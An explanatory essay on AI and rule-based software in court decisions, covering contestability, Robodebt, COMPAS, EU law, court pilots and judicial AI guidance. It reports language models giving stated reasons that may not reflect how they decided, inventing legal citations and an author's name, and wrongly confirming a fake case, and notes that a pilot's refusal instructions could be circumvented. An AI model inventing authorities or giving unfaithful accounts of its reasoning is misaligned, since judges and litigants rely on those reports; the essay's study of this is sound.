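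This works well for questions of law. The argument that R4 prevails over R3 because it is more specific has the same merit whoever wrote it, and a judge can check every step against the two Acts. A reader can also find a mistake in the reasons without knowing how the model works. One of the cases Raina and colleagues used, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. In one assessment, GPT-5.4 wrote that its analysis "strongly supports" a finding that the state's interference was unlawful. That finding would have been enough to establish a violation, but the model continued with the remaining steps as if lawfulness were still undecided.

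The comparison fails when good reasons are available for either result, as with the factory worker. If a model can write equally sound paragraphs for the landlord and the tenant, checking the one it gives cannot reveal why the tenant lost. The cause might have been the year's warning or the tenant's foreign surname. Law students who graded GPT-5.4's assessments for completeness gave an average of 4.27 out of 5 when its prediction matched the Court's decision and 4.20 when it did not. The grades therefore gave almost no indication of which predictions were right, though the sample was small, with 22 cases assessed under different prompts.

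Reviewing a judge's reasons has the same weakness, and legal systems do not rely on it alone. A judge with a personal interest in a case has to step aside, hearings are normally public, and several judges often sit together on appeals. These safeguards exist partly because a biased judge can write a well-reasoned judgment. A court that checks only the merits of a model's reasons uses only one of the safeguards that apply to judges.

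Judges also commit themselves by giving reasons. A judge who writes that a shortage of local work made the hardship unavoidable will have to apply that reasoning to the next tenant or explain why that case is different. A language model's reasons in one case do not affect its answer in the next unless somebody puts them into the prompt.

In one respect, though, a model is easier to check than a judge, who cannot forget a case and decide it again with a different surname on the file. A lawyer with access to the same model and prompt can run the case a hundred times with each surname and compare the results, without having to trust the stated reasons.

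## How a party can challenge the output

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to find an error in a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. For example, a lawyer in an eviction case might find that a foreign surname changes the model's answer. The lawyer has found an error, but the eviction stands until a court acts on it. The help a system can give depends on what the person disputes.

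Suppose the landlord won under R4, and the tenant's lawyer can inspect or rerun the software.

| The tenant disputes | Rule-based system | Language model | Expert rules with questions to a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact: the accounts show last May's rent as a repair charge | The entry is in the full trace, and the lawyer can correct it and rerun the program | The lawyer can correct the file and rerun the model, but the answer may also vary by chance | The accounts work as in a rule-based system, but the lawyer must check what the model took from letters |
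| The choice of rule: R3 should prevail over R4 | A priority rule that somebody can reverse, but no sign of rules that nobody encoded | Whatever the answer mentions about R3, with no line to change | As in a rule-based system |
| The interpretation: R2 should also limit R4 | One condition, present or missing in the encoding of R4 | A reading that the prompt can prescribe, though the model may not follow it | As in a rule-based system |
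| The application: a year's warning was little use in a one-factory town | Only the yes or no that a user entered | Reasons, which may not be faithful | The question, the guidance on case law and the model's reasons |

Correcting a fact does not always change the outcome. If May's rent was paid, the arrears fall from seven months to six, and R4 still applies because it requires at least six. With a trace, the lawyer can see this before paying for a hearing, and can also see that correcting a second month's entry as well would change the result. Prajescu and Confalonieri call the first point semi-factual (the outcome would have been the same anyway) and the second counterfactual.

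A classifier produces no trace, but a method called LORE can produce something similar. It examines how the classifier's answers depend on its inputs and derives a simple rule for the case, plus rules for what would have changed the outcome. The lawyer can then test a claim such as "the model rejects tenants who had more than six months' warning". However, the derived rule only approximates the model's behaviour and may not hold for a slightly different tenant.

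The tenant may also object that the court should not have used the software at all. This objection depends little on the program's design. The tenant first has to find out that the court used the software, and cannot tell this from a judgment that reads like any other. The tenant then needs a law that forbids or limits such use.

### How a correction spreads

If an appeal court holds that R2 limits R4, an encoder can add one condition to R4, and the system will apply the new reading to every later case. The housing agency can also rerun its old files to find tenants who lost under the old reading, including those who never complained. A mistake in the added condition would affect all the same cases.

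Somebody could add the appeal court's ruling to a language model's prompt. The model would probably apply it in the January case, but nobody could tell from reading the prompt what else had changed. In the experiment by Simpson and colleagues, an instruction prevented some wrongful refusals but caused a larger number of wrongful approvals. The effects of retraining are even harder to predict, because it alters numbers that the model also uses for unrelated questions.

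A corrected model needs testing on cases with agreed answers, both before and after the change. Even a good result leaves some doubt, because a model that errs in 3% of cases has about a one in twenty chance of getting 100 independent test cases all right. When an encoder changes a rule, a lawyer can read the new line, but the change still needs testing for its effects on other rules.

In a system that puts separate questions to a model, only the question with new guidance needs a full new test.

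A party who wins an appeal normally gets a new decision in that case only. Unless somebody corrects the software, it may repeat the same mistake in other cases.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the main counter-example to the claim that simple rules are easy to challenge. From 2015, the benefits agency Centrelink compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office, and from 2016 it did this largely automatically. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the program spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

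Benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so averaging was reliable only for people with steady pay. For example, someone might work for half the year and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Their hypothetical benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

```
real income         13 fortnights at $2,000, then 13 at $0
averaged income     26,000 / 26                    =  $1,000 a fortnight

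benefit due on real income        13 × 500         =  $6,500
benefit due on averaged income    13 × (500 - 400) =  $1,300

"debt"              6,500 - 1,300                  =  $5,200
```

The person owes nothing. A trace of this calculation would be complete, faithful and short enough to print on the letter.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The law required the agency to establish that a debt existed, but the agency sent a letter and left the recipient to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted in 2017 that the first letters left out the scheme's helpline number.

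Some people challenged their debts and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

Deanna Amato brought the case that ended this. Centrelink had claimed that she owed more than A$2,700 and had seized her tax refund, but when it obtained her real pay records, the debt shrank to A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared that the averaged figures could not support the debt. In 2021, when he approved a class action settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million.

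A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The Commission recommended that agencies using automated decisions explain them in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

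Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, but its formula had no basis in the statute. A person who received only a demand for money had little chance of discovering that. Because the same simple formula had produced all the debts, one legal argument was eventually enough to overturn them, and the government could work out whom to repay.

A learned model's output is harder to challenge. According to Prajescu and Confalonieri, the tax authorities in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used an opaque model to identify possible fraudsters, and it was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. A family could not have detected this pattern from its own file, because doing so required comparing many families.

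### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant knew that the court had a risk score for him but could not find out how it was calculated. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge's report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a questionnaire and criminal records. The judge mentioned the high scores when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated the weights used to calculate the scores as a trade secret.

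Loomis argued that nobody can check the accuracy of a secret calculation, and that a score based on groups of offenders does not give a defendant an individual sentence. Loomis also objected that the program took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the program, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

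The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it must come with written warnings. The warnings say, among other things, that the method is secret, that the score describes groups, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. They give a defence lawyer general objections but do not help the lawyer show that a particular defendant's score is wrong.

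The right to check the inputs helps a party less than the court assumed. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), Rebecca Wexler describes Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a mistake in one of the answers, but without the weights he could not show how much it mattered or persuade anyone to correct it. With a rule trace, or the right to run the program again with the corrected answer, he could have shown its effect in minutes.

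### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

European law gives people in this position more rights, although much of it does not apply yet. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output of a high-risk system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The court, as the system's user, must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

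In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk court systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then fall under the Act only once their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installed a tool in 2027 and did not significantly change its design might therefore have until 2030.

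The regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed the rules that define them. If a tenant cited the article in December 2026 to ask for an explanation, the court could reply that no system counts as high-risk yet.

It is also unclear which tools the category covers. The Act's text, as SpringLex reproduces it, refers to systems that assist a court "in researching and interpreting facts and the law and in applying the law". A literal encoding would require a system to do both, but according to the AI Act Service Desk, either is enough. On its reading, a program that picks precedents by analysing the facts of the case is high-risk, while a keyword search is not. A program that only checks a judge's finished draft for overlooked factual questions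 is exempt, so Article 86 would not cover it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning.

A rule-based system may fall outside the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count expert systems and deductive engines as AI, even though people wrote their rules. But they repeat the Act's statement that AI does not include systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Nationality Act program, which chains rules together to reach a conclusion, would probably count as AI, while a formula that divides annual income by 26 probably would not.

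Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) objects that the guidelines seem to exclude basic rules and include complex ones without a clear reason. If basic rules are excluded, people would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a decision made with a formula like Robodebt's.

### Data protection and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of the type of technology. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is automated. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet.

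The Court held that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that if the firm claims a trade secret, the matter can go to proceedings behind closed doors. Loomis had no such procedure for testing the secrecy claim.

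The ruling leaves a large gap for the tenant because, as Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, the GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, while most court software assists a human judge. The earlier SCHUFA ruling (2023) makes this limit less certain. The Court treated a credit score as an automated decision because another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts. That reasoning might cover a judge who nearly always followed a score, but SCHUFA concerned contracts, and a judge who has heard both sides is in a different position from a phone company.

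Article 86 is meant to cover assisted decisions too. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the provision probably won't add much in practice because it is limited to high-risk systems and has to coexist with the GDPR right.

Neither law explicitly favours one kind of system, but a rule-based system can meet the standard in C-203/22 most easily. The court could tell the tenant that R4 determined the result and that arrears of five months would have changed it. Handing over only the code or the full trace would not be enough. With a classifier, someone would have to rerun the case with altered facts to provide the same information.

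A language model can write a readable explanation of any decision, but the Court asked for the principles actually applied, and the explanation may not reflect them. Rerunning the model with altered facts would give better evidence of those principles. The same applies to each answer the model gives in a system where it does only part of the work.

Metikoš and Van Domselaar show that current explanations fall far short of this. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict outcomes but gives users only a general description of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a language model to classify a case by its legal merits and then give specific reasons. INACIA's reasons look more useful to a party, if they accurately reflect how the model reached its classification.

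How much this matters depends on why people should be able to challenge decisions. If the purpose is to correct errors, an unfaithful explanation can lead the tenant to challenge the wrong error. If it is to treat the tenant with respect, the court owes the tenant a hearing even when the result would not change. Metikoš and Van Domselaar favour a third approach, which starts from the relationship between the court and the people before it and focuses on whether those people can use their rights in practice.

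Older law may prove more useful than either regulation. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a reasoned judgment and adversarial proceedings, which require a court to disclose the relevant documents it holds. Metikoš and Van Domselaar report that no case has yet clarified how these guarantees apply to judicial AI. A tenant could argue that a program's output and the prompt that produced it are such documents.

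### Arguments that a party can edit

A tenant who has learned from an explanation what to dispute still needs a way to dispute it. The AI Act provides almost no procedure for this apart from a right to complain. Some researchers want to build one into the software. In *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues argue that a contestable system must be able to take in a person's objections and revise its decision. They argue that argumentation frameworks suit this because an objection is just another argument.

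Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) built a version with language models in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. The model does not answer directly. It writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1, and an ordinary program combines them:

```
A  =  1 - (1 - a1)(1 - a2)...      combined strength of the attackers
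S  =  1 - (1 - s1)(1 - s2)...      combined strength of the supporters

if A is at least S    strength  =  start - start × (A - S)
if S is greater       strength  =  start + (1 - start) × (S - A)
```

In an example with invented figures, the claim that the hardship was unavoidable has a starting strength of 0.5. "There was little other work nearby" supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, and "the tenant had a year's warning" attacks it with a strength of 0.8. The claim ends at 0.4, and the tenant loses the point because this is below 0.5.

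The tenant now counters the warning by arguing that, for months, the owner had also told staff that a buyer might keep the factory open. This argument has a strength of 0.5 and cuts the strength of the warning from 0.8 to 0.4. The strength of the claim rises to 0.6, and the tenant wins the point. Everyone can see which argument changed the result, and the landlord can attack it in turn.

The method was about as accurate as ordinary prompting on three sets of factual claims. Freedman and colleagues also proved that strengthening an argument on one side can never help the other, which no one can guarantee when adding a sentence to a prompt.

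The strengths are open to the same objection as degrees of truth in fuzzy logic, since no law sets the strength of a year's warning at 0.8. Repeating an argument also increases the combined strength. Five arguments with a strength of only 0.3 each combine to 0.83, so a landlord's lawyer could outweigh the shortage of work by making one weak point in five ways. A judge would notice the repetition, but a program used in court would need someone to remove the duplicates.

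These experiments measured accuracy on claims and did not involve people contesting decisions that affected them. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people invented loan decisions and varied whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether applicants could appeal. Participants rated the information as fairer when applicants received an explanation, and the procedure as fairer when applicants could appeal. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

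Those ratings measure how fair a process seems, and a process can seem fair even when people miss its errors. A more useful experiment for courts would give people wrong decisions from each kind of system and count how many find the mistake and get it corrected. The teams that encoded American bankruptcy law for Escher and colleagues did not recognise the errors in their own tools, so a tenant without a lawyer might well miss similar errors.

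## How courts use these systems

Courts mostly use software for tasks surrounding a decision, such as guiding the parties or sorting files. A few systems draft the decision itself, but a person still has to sign it.

### Tools in use

The best-known rule-based tool is the Solution Explorer of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal that opened in 2016 and hears small claims and other disputes. Experts wrote its questions and the branches between them. For example, someone who wants a refund for a faulty fridge answers a question about the purchase, and the answer determines the next question. At the end, the user gets plain-language information about their legal position, the right application form and sometimes a template letter for the other side. If the parties do not settle, a human tribunal member decides the claim. The tribunal publishes usage counts and satisfaction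 surveys, but neither measures how often the guide gives wrong information. Escher and colleagues tested bankruptcy tools whose makers had missed errors of this kind.

German courts have turned to learned models for mass claims. The Frankfurt Local Court, which receives thousands of claims a year over late and cancelled flights, has tested a program called Frauke. It extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the file, then offers the judge matching passages from earlier judgments. Frauke closely resembles the AI Act Service Desk's example of a system that is high-risk because of its combined output. In Stuttgart, the Higher Regional Court uses OLGA to sort appeals about manipulated diesel engines by features such as engine type, so that judges can deal with similar cases together. IBM, which helped build OLGA, claims that it cuts processing time by more than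 half.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court and the University of Brasília built Victor, a classifier that sorts incoming appeals by the recurring legal questions they raise. In December 2024 the court added MARIA, a language model that drafts case summaries and reports. Also in 2024, the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, China, introduced a language-model system that covers the whole procedure, from checking the claim at filing to drafting the judgment. China's Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide for them.

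The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator comes closest to deciding cases. The association launched it in November 2025 for construction disputes that both sides want settled on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims, and the parties can correct the summary before it continues. This is a useful safeguard because they can catch a misreading before it affects the result. The system then analyses the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits and signs. The association forecast savings in time and cost before the system had handled its first case.

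### A pilot with 22 judges

The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a more detailed evaluation in Canada. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges in Quebec tried nine assistants based on language models. Each assistant had one task, and most had their own documents, such as the Civil Code. The project team switched off web browsing and blocked the model's general knowledge. It also instructed the assistants to refuse requests to draft judgments, interpret legal texts or summarise long documents, though it concedes that a determined user could get round these instructions.

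The judges used the assistants mainly for writing and translation. Of 893 sessions, 479 were with the writing assistant, 154 with the translator and 149 with the four assistants for statutes. The report's figures show that use of the Criminal Code assistant fell by 15% and use of the Bankruptcy Act assistant by 45%, although its text states that use of every assistant grew.

Sixteen of the 19 judges who answered the final survey agreed that the assistants made some tasks more efficient, and 12 recommended giving them to all judges. These judges had volunteered for the pilot, which did not measure whether judgments improved. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because the participants needed so much support.

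The team also asked each assistant ten invented questions and scored the answers itself. The statute assistants quoted the expected article every time, but only 50–80% of their answers were complete, depending on the statute. For the court's internal family law handbook, 40% of answers were complete. A judge cannot tell from an accurate quotation whether another provision also matters.

Some of the results concern over-reliance. The project required judges to verify everything, yet only nine of the 19 agreed that the answers needed significant verification. The assistant that corrects citations invented the first name of a journal article's author in one of its ten tests. User satisfaction with it was 90.9%, the joint highest, and the report suggests that users may not notice such errors.

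### What judges may use AI for

Courts in Canada and in England and Wales issued new guidance on judges' use of AI between August and October 2026. Quebec's four levels of court adopted theirs on 31 August, in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. These guidelines are recommendations and do not encourage judges to use AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued for England and Wales on 9 October, describes its approach as "cautious but positive". On 20 October the Canadian Judicial Council replaced its 2024 guidelines for federally appointed judges. The Council now sorts uses into permitted, limited and prohibited, according to Vernier (2026) in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*.

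| Step | England and Wales | Quebec | Canadian Judicial Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting facts in order | Chronologies piloted | Only facts the judge has already identified | Permitted for undisputed facts |
| Spotting inconsistencies in evidence | Document analysis piloted | Advised against | Limited; needs an independent check |
| Weighing evidence and credibility | Closed | Closed | Closed |
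| Finding law | 2025 guidance warns against it | Only searches within a specified source | Ranges of sentences or damages, with an independent check |
| Wording the judgment | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | Draft judgments may not go into the tool | Polishing the judge's own text permitted; translating draft reasons limited |
| Deciding the outcome | Closed | Closed | Closed |

The English entries come partly from Scottish Legal News' *England*, which reports that AI may not decide outcomes or replace the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work". Judges may use only approved tools, which must have web access disabled. The warning about legal research comes from the older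 guidance for individual judges, summarised in the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*. The government seems more ambitious, since Scottish Legal News reported in June that the Ministry of Justice would test AI assistants for Crown Court judges, with legal research among the assistants' tasks.

Both Canadian documents apply to judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal, but they differ on whether judges may use AI to polish the wording of judgments. The Council lets judges use AI to polish text they have written. The Quebec guidelines also allow this, except for draft judgments. According to the Quebec guidelines, no court-approved tool is available yet, five months after the pilot ended.

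The Quebec guidelines try to separate two kinds of selection in fact-finding. A judge may use AI for "descriptive" selection, which produces a checkable account of what someone said or wrote and in what order. Only the judge may perform "normative" selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible. The two are hard to separate in practice because every summary leaves something out. If a model's summary of the tenant's testimony omits a remark about a possible buyer for the factory, the model has in effect treated the remark as irrelevant. A judge who hasn't yet considered whether R2 limits R4 cannot tell which omissions are harmless.

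Judges can use an optional checklist attached to the guidelines to check whether they worked out an analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of it, and avoided using generated text as a starting point for their reasons.

South Africa is still finishing its policy, and some judges have gone ahead without one. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes an August judgment about a repossessed Mercedes. The borrower argued that the bank had not credited his manual payments. Judge Wentzel-Thompson had ChatGPT reconcile his payment records with the bank's ledger, checked the result, ruled for the bank and disclosed all this in the judgment. This is the same kind of work as calculating the January tenant's arrears. In Canada, using ChatGPT this way would probably break the Council's ban on putting court documents into tools outside the court's control. The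 Council's guidelines generally do not require individual judges to disclose their use of AI, but because Judge Wentzel-Thompson did, the borrower knows which part of the judgment to check.

### Whether the rules distinguish rule-based tools

Quebec's guidelines cover only generative AI, which they define as producing content from statistical models trained on data. They therefore do not cover rule-based programs like the one for the British Nationality Act, although a judge who adopted such a program's conclusion would also be letting software decide the outcome. The guidelines urge caution partly because generative tools are opaque, but a program that produces a trace of its reasoning is much less so. The guidelines do not discuss rule-based programs, so their exclusion seems to be an unintended result of the definition.

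The first edition of the Canadian guidelines, by the Canadian Judicial Council (2024), was broader and aimed to raise awareness of the risks of "any form of artificial intelligence". The English guidance makes a different distinction, based on lawyers' experience with the tools. Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* quotes a passage about tools that lawyers have long used "without difficulty", such as software that sorts documents for disclosure. Many of those tools are statistical. A long record of use is a sensible reason for trust, but what a judge needs to check depends on the type of tool. A judge using a rule-based tool needs to ask who encoded R4 and which reading they chose, while one using a language model needs to check every source and fact in its output.

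### Decisions with invented authorities

Judges have issued decisions containing AI-generated errors, and in several cases someone other than the judge had used the AI. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained false quotations and other mistakes. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers, and Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi said that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft an order. Both judges replaced their rulings and tightened their review of drafts. Rules addressed only to judges would not cover this use by staff. Canadian Lawyer's survey of Canadian courts, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, found only three with rules on how law clerks may use these tools.

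In Georgia, a trial court refused to reopen a divorce in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The error seems to have come from the husband's lawyer, who had apparently drafted the order. In June 2025 the Court of Appeals set the order aside, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice opened an investigation in 2023 after a federal judge signed a decision that cited invented precedents. The judge attributed the mistake to a staff member.

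Quebec had two reported cases of non-existent citations in the months before its guidelines. In March 2026, *La Presse* reported that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist. Nobody had established that AI was the cause, but according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the episode made the new rules seem more urgent. On 22 April, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award in a dispute between a care providers' association and a health authority. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) explains that the arbitrator had relied on non-existent references that were central to the reasoning. The award might have survived if it had contained only one false citation on a side issue.

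Checking a citation with a language model is no substitute for looking it up. Mawson describes a South African case from January 2025 in which a party cited nine cases, only two of which existed. Judge Bezuidenhout entered one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT, and the output wrongly stated both that the case existed and that it was relevant.

These cases came to light because an invented authority is easy to detect once someone checks. If a judge signed a model's draft that gave too much weight to the year's warning, the tenant's lawyer would have no invented case to find. The known errors are therefore a poor guide to how often AI has affected decisions, and they probably overrepresent those that are easiest to prove.

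### How advice changes judges' decisions

Even bad advice can influence a legal professional. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave 52 German legal professionals the file of a repeat shoplifter and had them roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before choosing a sentence. Those who rolled 3 chose an average of 5.3 months on probation, and those who rolled 9 chose 7.8. Psychologists call this anchoring. Quebec's checklist addresses it by having judges form a view before they consult the tool.

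In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) gave a judge risk assessments in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 first-arrest cases. The assessments had little effect on the judge's bail decisions. In a later analysis of the same experiment, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessments did not measurably improve decisions about cash bail, and that following them automatically would have produced worse decisions. *Man and machine* also reports modest effects.

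Judges can use risk scores selectively even when the scores have a small average effect. In Kentucky, a 2011 law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Alex Albright found that judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar ones. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that sentencing scores did not reduce imprisonment overall, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants even when the scores rated them as high-risk. That leniency may well be right, since many people think youth reduces blame. Judges in both states followed the advice in some cases and not others, and a party could not easily tell from a single judgment whether the judge had followed it.

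These findings may not carry over from risk scores, which come without reasons, to language models that explain their advice at length. Experiments on explanations are more relevant, although most have used lay people. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had participants judge the tone of reviews and answer logic questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

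Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can help people reject an AI system's wrong answers. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a system that sometimes gave the wrong exit. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quick to check. Explanations made little difference when checking them took as much effort as solving the maze. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and often decide to trust the system because checking is too much work.

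### Whether a judge would check a trace or a draft

None of these experiments showed judges the same wrong result both as a rule trace and as a fluent draft, so they cannot show which one a judge is more likely to check. The maze studies suggest that this depends on the error.

If somebody records May's rent as a repair charge, the arrears figure will be wrong. A short trace puts "arrears: 7 months" on its own line, so the judge can check it against the accounts in a minute. A draft may give the same figure in the middle of a fluent paragraph, where it is easier to miss. A trace that prints the whole calculation loses this advantage.

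A mistake of interpretation may be easier to catch in the draft than in the trace. Judges spend their careers finding weak points in legal prose, and they can argue against a paragraph claiming that R2 does not limit R4. In a trace, the same choice appears only as a missing condition. Whether the hardship was unavoidable is harder to check in both formats. The trace line "The hardship was unavoidable: no" gives a judge only the answer to evaluate, while a persuasive paragraph may make the judge feel that somebody has already evaluated the question. The law students' grades for GPT-5.4's assessments are some evidence that good prose does not help readers spot a bad result.

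Workload probably matters as much as format. A judge with one difficult appeal may check everything, but a judge with several hundred flight-delay claims has a strong reason to accept the suggested text, especially if the last fifty suggestions were right. The English requirement to verify every output applies to both judges, but is much harder for the second to follow.
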